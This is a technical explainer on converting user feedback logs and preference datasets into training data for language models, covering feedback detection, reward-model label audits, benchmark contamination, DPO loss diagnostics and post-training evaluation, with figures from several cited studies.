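*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes prompts for three steps. The first is to extract suggestions from a user's replies and phrase them as things to do, ignoring small talk and new questions. The second is to write a complete revised answer, and the third is to check an answer against the suggestions.

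If the comment were about D, the suggestions would be to shorten the answer and correct its second sentence. The correction is harder to make because the comment doesn't include the right fact, so the revision may replace one mistake with another. The revision also has to work as a first answer to the original question about bread, so it can't begin with "You're right, here's a shorter version."

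A comment can also add a request that wasn't in the prompt. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on the vegan recipe with the original prompt would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. A language model judged that 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations should apply to all users with the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. A converter could still use some of the feedback that doesn't apply to everyone by adding the user's request to the prompt.

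Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often comments helped a model fix a problem. They used answers with errors they had inserted, such as a swapped cause and effect, and answers that real users had complained about. The table shows the percentage of problems fixed, as judged by a language model.

| Model revising the answer | Inserted errors: no comment | With comment | Real complaints: no comment | With comment |
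|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 77.9 | 26 | 53 |

Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised Qwen's rate from 49.2% to 59.5% in a smaller test. This suggests that a thumbs down might also help to produce a revision, although every answer in that test did contain an error.

Choosing the better of two revisions is a poor way to check whether a comment was followed. For inserted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given the comment, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%, counting ties as failures. Asking directly whether the revision follows the comment is a more sensible check, but it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real complaints (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for inserted errors). The last two columns of the table are therefore uncertain.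 Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the revisions.

### Feedback in conversation logs

Users often comment without being asked, and their comments remain in the conversation logs. Anyone converting these logs into training data must first decide which messages are feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in about 90% of the follow-up messages in 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The two studies used different samples and also defined feedback differently, since Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback.

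Automatic detection of feedback adds errors. In fully annotated conversations, for every 100 messages that contained feedback, GPT-4o-mini found 36 and also flagged about 23 messages that didn't contain any. The human annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.70), so unclear definitions explain only part of the errors.

The few positive messages need particular care. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering harmful requests, sometimes to encourage more harmful answers. With 17 negative labels for every positive one, KTO's rule would weight each positive label at least 17 times as heavily as a negative one, including labels that come from mistaken or malicious praise.

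Liu and colleagues tested both KTO on labels from these logs and supervised training on revised answers. The results below are for WildChat. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part tasks, and on longer, more detailed requests from WildBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new and revised answers.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench: Mistral-7B | WildBench: Vicuna-7B | WildBench: Mistral-7B |
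|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions that follow the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral but not Vicuna. It was trained without GPT-4o-mini's better answers, which puts it at a disadvantage in the comparison with the other rows. Revisions gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse than new answers on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on users' unstated wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely. Training on the vegan recipe would have this effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue instead that language model judges undervalue corrections, but they tested this on individual revisions, not on trained models.

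Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on feedback from logs. They sorted reactions into five levels, dropped the neutral ones and kept about 186,000 examples. The model estimated the probabilities that an answer deserved more than 1, 2 and 3 points out of 4. Its score was 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gave 2.6. This method keeps the order of the levels without assuming they are equally far apart, and it does not require paired answers. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below most conventional reward models in the comparison, but it scored highest on a harder test that penalises a preference for style and length.

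Some of the complaints were about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in preferring refusals over harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, but its accuracy in preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

Polite reactions are another source of error. Kongsilp trained a model to classify user reactions, mainly on Peng and colleagues' labels, and it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A later version mistook polite reactions to failure for success in simulated online shopping, and three of the five agents trained on its judgements collapsed. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with this version performed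 close to the level achieved by training on true successes. Their performance later declined, even though the accepted examples remained mostly correct. Across 97 two-week runs, agents generally did worse the more failures their training data contained (rank correlation −0.81).

Even a clear complaint may apply to only part of an answer, so *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares each token's probability with and without the user's next message in the context. Suppose a user asks for yes or no, gets a paragraph and replies "I said YES or NO only." If the complaint lowers the probability of the paragraph's first word from 0.5 to 0.05, the training signal for that word is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, while words whose probability doesn't change get a signal of zero. The method needs the exact wording of the complaint, so it can't be used if a converter replaces the complaint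 with a thumbs down.

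## Checking a converted dataset

Most conversion faults raise no error message, so developers have to look for them. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, because reading a few examples takes minutes, while finding out how the data affect a model requires a training run.

### Reading decoded examples

Checking should start with the finished examples, after the software has applied the template, tokenised the text and truncated it. A short program can turn the token numbers back into text and mark which tokens count in the loss. For supervised fine-tuning on A, it should show 12 uncounted prompt tokens and then 121 counted ones, the last of which is the end token. This output makes it easy to see a second start token, a missing end token or a mask that begins one token late. Once someone has confirmed what a correct example looks like, a program can test every row for the same properties.

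Reading the rows also reveals bad answers that are correctly formatted. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback pair whose prompt requires a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The chosen answer starts with the right number, 13, but continues with a long series of other problems and solutions, many of them wrong. RE-PO, a training method that estimates how far to trust each label, gave this pair's label a confidence of about 0.04.

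A small random sample often misses rare faults. A sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of the file, but only a 10% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. Reading the longest, shortest and highest-scored examples as well can catch faults that the sample misses. Argilla found incorrect scores in UltraFeedback by sorting the examples by score.

### Prompts, ties and contradictions

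The two texts in a preference pair should have identical tokens up to and including the assistant marker, and different tokens somewhere after it. A program can check this for every pair. The check catches mismatched prompts like those in Argilla's Dolly example, as well as pairs that truncation has made identical. It misses cases where an annotator answered an edited question but the converter attached the original question to both texts. Finding those requires comparing the prompt in the file with the one the annotator saw.

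Ties are easy to count if the original scores are still available. Direct contradictions, where one row prefers A to C and another prefers C to A, are also easy to count. Contradictions between similar prompts are harder to find. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for them in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset by showing a language model similar pairs before the pair being checked. If the similar pairs follow a consistent preference, the model assigns a very low probability to a label that contradicts them. An arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the suspicious cases, which yielded 3,873 flawed records. Filters that scored each record separately missed over 99% of these records.

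The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO for one pass over the data. At step 100, the loss was almost the same for flawed and clean records. After that, it kept falling for the clean records but rose well above 0.693 for the flawed ones. The implicit rewards contradicted most of the flawed labels throughout training. The model had evidently learned the preference shared by the surrounding records. Labelling errors would produce this pattern, but so would honest labels from annotators with unusual tastes, and deleting those labels would favour the majority's preferences.

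### Counting what each filter removes

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives counts for each stage of filtering binarised UltraFeedback. Kim and Lee wanted to train separate model components for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, the four qualities GPT-4 had rated.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---:|
| Binarised dataset | about 55,000 |
| Keep pairs with all ratings, a chosen answer preferred overall and at most 6,000 tokens | 43,080 |
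| Keep pairs whose chosen answer has the higher rating on at least one quality | 37,663 |
| Set aside 2,000 pairs for validation | 35,663 |
| Balance the four qualities | 21,828 |

The first filter combines three rules, so its count doesn't show how many pairs it removed for length alone. The second removed 5,417 pairs in which the chosen answer was preferred overall but didn't score higher on any of the four ratings. Kim and Lee made the largest cut, 13,835 pairs, to balance the dataset rather than to remove errors. They assigned each pair to the quality with the widest gap in ratings, then cut every group to the size of the smallest. They broke ties using a fixed order that started with helpfulness, which probably helps explain why helpfulness had 14,169 pairs before balancing and truthfulness only 5,749.

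Each step should also log the typical length of chosen and rejected answers and how often the chosen one is longer. A sudden change points to a filter or length limit that favours short or long answers. Averages alone can hide differences between data sources. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer in half the pairs and 100 tokens shorter in the other half, the averages are equal, even though one source may teach the model to write long answers and another short ones.

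### Splits and test questions

The project has to set some data aside before training anything, including the small classifiers described below. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, recommends splitting by a stable prompt or conversation identifier so that related pairs stay together. The bread record gives five pairs without ties. If a program puts each pair into the validation set with a probability of 10%, there is a 41% chance that the record ends up in both the training and validation sets. A reward model might then rank B above C in validation because it was trained on pairs in which C was rejected. Splitting by identifier prevents this but misses reworded prompts stored under another identifier, such as "What makes bread stale?"

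Public benchmarks can leak into training data in a similar way. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Argilla learned this from AllenAI researchers after training Notus, and warned that the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. Zephyr led on TruthfulQA, so excluding that test increases Notus's lead on the academic benchmarks from 0.74 points to 1.38.

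Kim and Lee found that 747 of the 817 questions in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA appeared word for word in the full binarised dataset, and 576 appeared in the 37,663 pairs left after filtering. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the correct option the highest probability on 43.33% of all 817 questions and on 44.81% of the 241 that weren't in the filtered pairs. The implied score on the other 576 is 42.7%, so the model doesn't seem to have benefited much from the overlap. This evidence is limited because chance can move a score on 241 questions by about 3 points, and balancing may have removed some of the 576 before training. Exact matching also misses paraphrased questions.

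### Length and prompt baselines

Two simple classifiers can show whether a model could predict the labels without judging the answers. One takes only the lengths of the two answers, in random order, and predicts which answer was chosen. The other takes only the prompt for one answer and predicts whether that answer was chosen or rejected. Both should be tested on held-out prompts.

If pairs are built correctly, the prompt classifier can't beat 50%, because the chosen and rejected answers share a prompt, so the classifier gets the same input with opposite labels. A higher score means that the prompts differ in a way that predicts the label, as with the footnote markers in Argilla's Dolly pairs. With unpaired labels, the classifier should be compared with always guessing the more common label, which is right 94% of the time in a file with 17 bad labels for every good one. A score above that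 baseline may mean only that some questions are harder, or it may mean that each topic came from a different source with its own labelling rule.

Neither classifier reads the answers, so any clue it uses to predict the label must come from something other than their content. A larger model trained on the same file can use the same clue to lower its loss. Predicting the label from length is less clearly a problem than predicting it from the prompt, because people may prefer a longer answer for the information in it.

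Comparing a reward model's accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter shows whether the model relies on length. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 640 of 1,000 held-out pairs. Always picking the longer answer then scores 64%. A reward model that gets 600 of those 640 pairs right and 100 of the other 360 scores 70%, but its accuracy is 94% when the chosen answer is longer and only 28% when it is shorter. Neither baseline detects other shortcuts, such as the emojis in Gemma's answers.

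### Auditing labels with a reward model

A reward model trained on other data can check every label by scoring both answers. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, did this for five public datasets:

- TuluDPO, with 272,898 pairs from several sources, including UltraFeedback
- ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs named after the training method
- UltraFeedback
- HelpSteer2, with pairs built from the average ratings
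- Code-Preference-Pairs, with over 55,000 pairs in which the rejected program contains deliberately inserted bugs.

The reward model, FsfairX, scored the chosen answer higher in 70% to 80% of the pairs in the first four datasets. The rate was higher for the code pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a small difference between two decent answers. This check would also reveal whether a converter had swapped the chosen and rejected columns, since the rate would fall to about 25%.

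A disagreement can be the reward model's mistake, though. If a share a of the labels is correct, the reward model is correct on a share b, and their errors are independent, they agree on

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the pairs. The table shows that very different combinations give nearly the same agreement. The last two columns give the share of correct labels after dropping or reversing the labels that the reward model contradicts.

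| Labels correct | Reward model correct | Agreement | After dropping | After reversing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 97% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 75% | 97% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% | 97% | 80% |

Dropping improves the remaining labels in every row but removes a quarter of the data. Reversing replaces the annotators' judgement with the reward model's, which makes the labels worse in the last row. Dropping is the safer choice when you don't know which row applies. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, tests both options.

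Errors are rarely independent in practice. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of the mistakes it was supposed to find there. The same problem may affect TuluDPO, which shares many prompts with UltraFeedback, mostly with only slightly different answers. Djuhera and colleagues checked their choice with a second reward model, Skywork, but only by comparing histograms of the score differences on TuluDPO and ORPO. The histograms had similar shapes, although Skywork's had more strongly negative values. Two models could produce similar histograms even if each rejected a different quarter of the pairs, so counting how many pairs both models reject would be a better test.

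*Clean First, Align Later* describes a method in which a committee of public reward models votes on each label. Another method it compares averages eight models trained on the suspect dataset itself. Averaging reduces random variation, but all eight models can learn the same bias towards length.

For records with more than two responses, Lee and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare the whole list of ratings with the scores from a judge, a reward model or a similarity measure. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional, but with positive scores it can stay high even when the order is wrong. If a reward model gave A, B, C and D scores of 2, 2, 5 and 3, the cosine similarity with the mean ratings in the bread record would be 0.81, even though the model scores C highest. Subtracting each list's average first gives −0.94, which reveals the disagreement.

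### What filtering achieved

Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs that FsfairX contradicted. They then used DPO to train two models on each dataset, starting from supervised versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama: all pairs | Llama: filtered | Qwen: all pairs | Qwen: filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
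| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are better evidence for the audit than the histograms, because the benchmarks don't depend on FsfairX. A test on HelpSteer3 suggests the gains didn't come simply from having less data. Removing contradicted pairs raised the average by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen, while keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps lowered it by 1.08 and 0.67.

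The team also combined the five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. It kept pairs with clear prompts, a chosen answer that FsfairX scored higher than the rejected one, and a high enough score for the chosen answer, then removed duplicate prompts. The resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO on average but worse on programming and instruction-following, so the team added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 for information-seeking and reasoning. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Llama scored 56.04 when trained on it, and Qwen scored 62.05. Six other models also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO.

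The reward-model filter was necessary but not sufficient. The recipe scored below TuluDPO without it (52.86 and 58.79) and even lower with that filter alone (51.74 and 57.77).

The result is weaker because the team adjusted the recipe after seeing the benchmark scores and used TruthfulQA as a benchmark even though UltraFeedback contains its questions. The overlap matters little here, since leaving TruthfulQA out reduces UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO from 2.1 to 1.7 points for Llama and from 2.5 to 2.4 for Qwen.

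### The first training step

At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference model should be identical. Both log-ratios are then zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.693, for any β, as the tutorial site walkinglabs also explains. Other starting losses suggest particular mistakes. The first two rows below use β = 0.1 and the earlier example, in which supervised training had favoured A over C by 12 in log-probability.

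| First loss | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | the reference is the model from before supervised training |
| 1.46 | the policy is the model from before supervised training |
| about 0.72, varying between batches | dropout is active in one model |
| 2.77 | the software adds up four batches instead of averaging them |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The tutorial site apxml disables it in the reference model by putting that model into evaluation mode. If dropout stays active in the policy, the log-ratios scatter around zero, and the average loss rises because unfavourable differences between them raise the loss more than favourable ones lower it. The figure of 0.72 is based on a standard deviation of 0.5 for β times the difference. Computing the reference probabilities in advance with another template can also shift the first loss.

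The initial loss is 0.693 only for ordinary DPO. Adding a next-token term raises it, and KTO with equal weights starts at 0.5.

A first loss of 0.693 is correct, but it is not evidence that the data is good. The two models initially give any text the same probability, so the loss is 0.693 even if the converter has swapped the chosen and rejected columns, mismatched the prompts or left out the end tokens. If the columns are swapped, the loss still falls normally afterwards as the policy learns to prefer the worse answers. A loss that stays at exactly 0.693 suggests that both texts in each pair are the same, or that the policy isn't being updated. The probability of the chosen answers can fall even when the data is good.

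### What only evaluation can show

Some problems depend on the model as well as the file. Code-Preference-Pairs did best in the label audit, and training on it raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.93 to 70.68. But it also lowered Llama's score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 60.41 to 53.38. Qwen gained about as much in programming and lost nothing on the other two tests. Both models trained on the same pairs, so inspecting the file could not have predicted the difference.

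Only evaluating the trained model can show whether it has learned a shortcut in the data, whether DPO has shifted probability from refusals to harmful answers, and whether the model stops properly in the finished product. The project should generate answers to held-out prompts with the production template and compare them with answers from before training. Useful measures include the median answer length, the share of answers that reach the length limit, and refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

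The reward model that filtered the data should not be the judge in such an evaluation. If FsfairX removed short answers because it gave them low scores, and then scored the trained model, that model's longer answers would look like an improvement. People who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them can catch this, provided they check facts as well as giving an overall impression.
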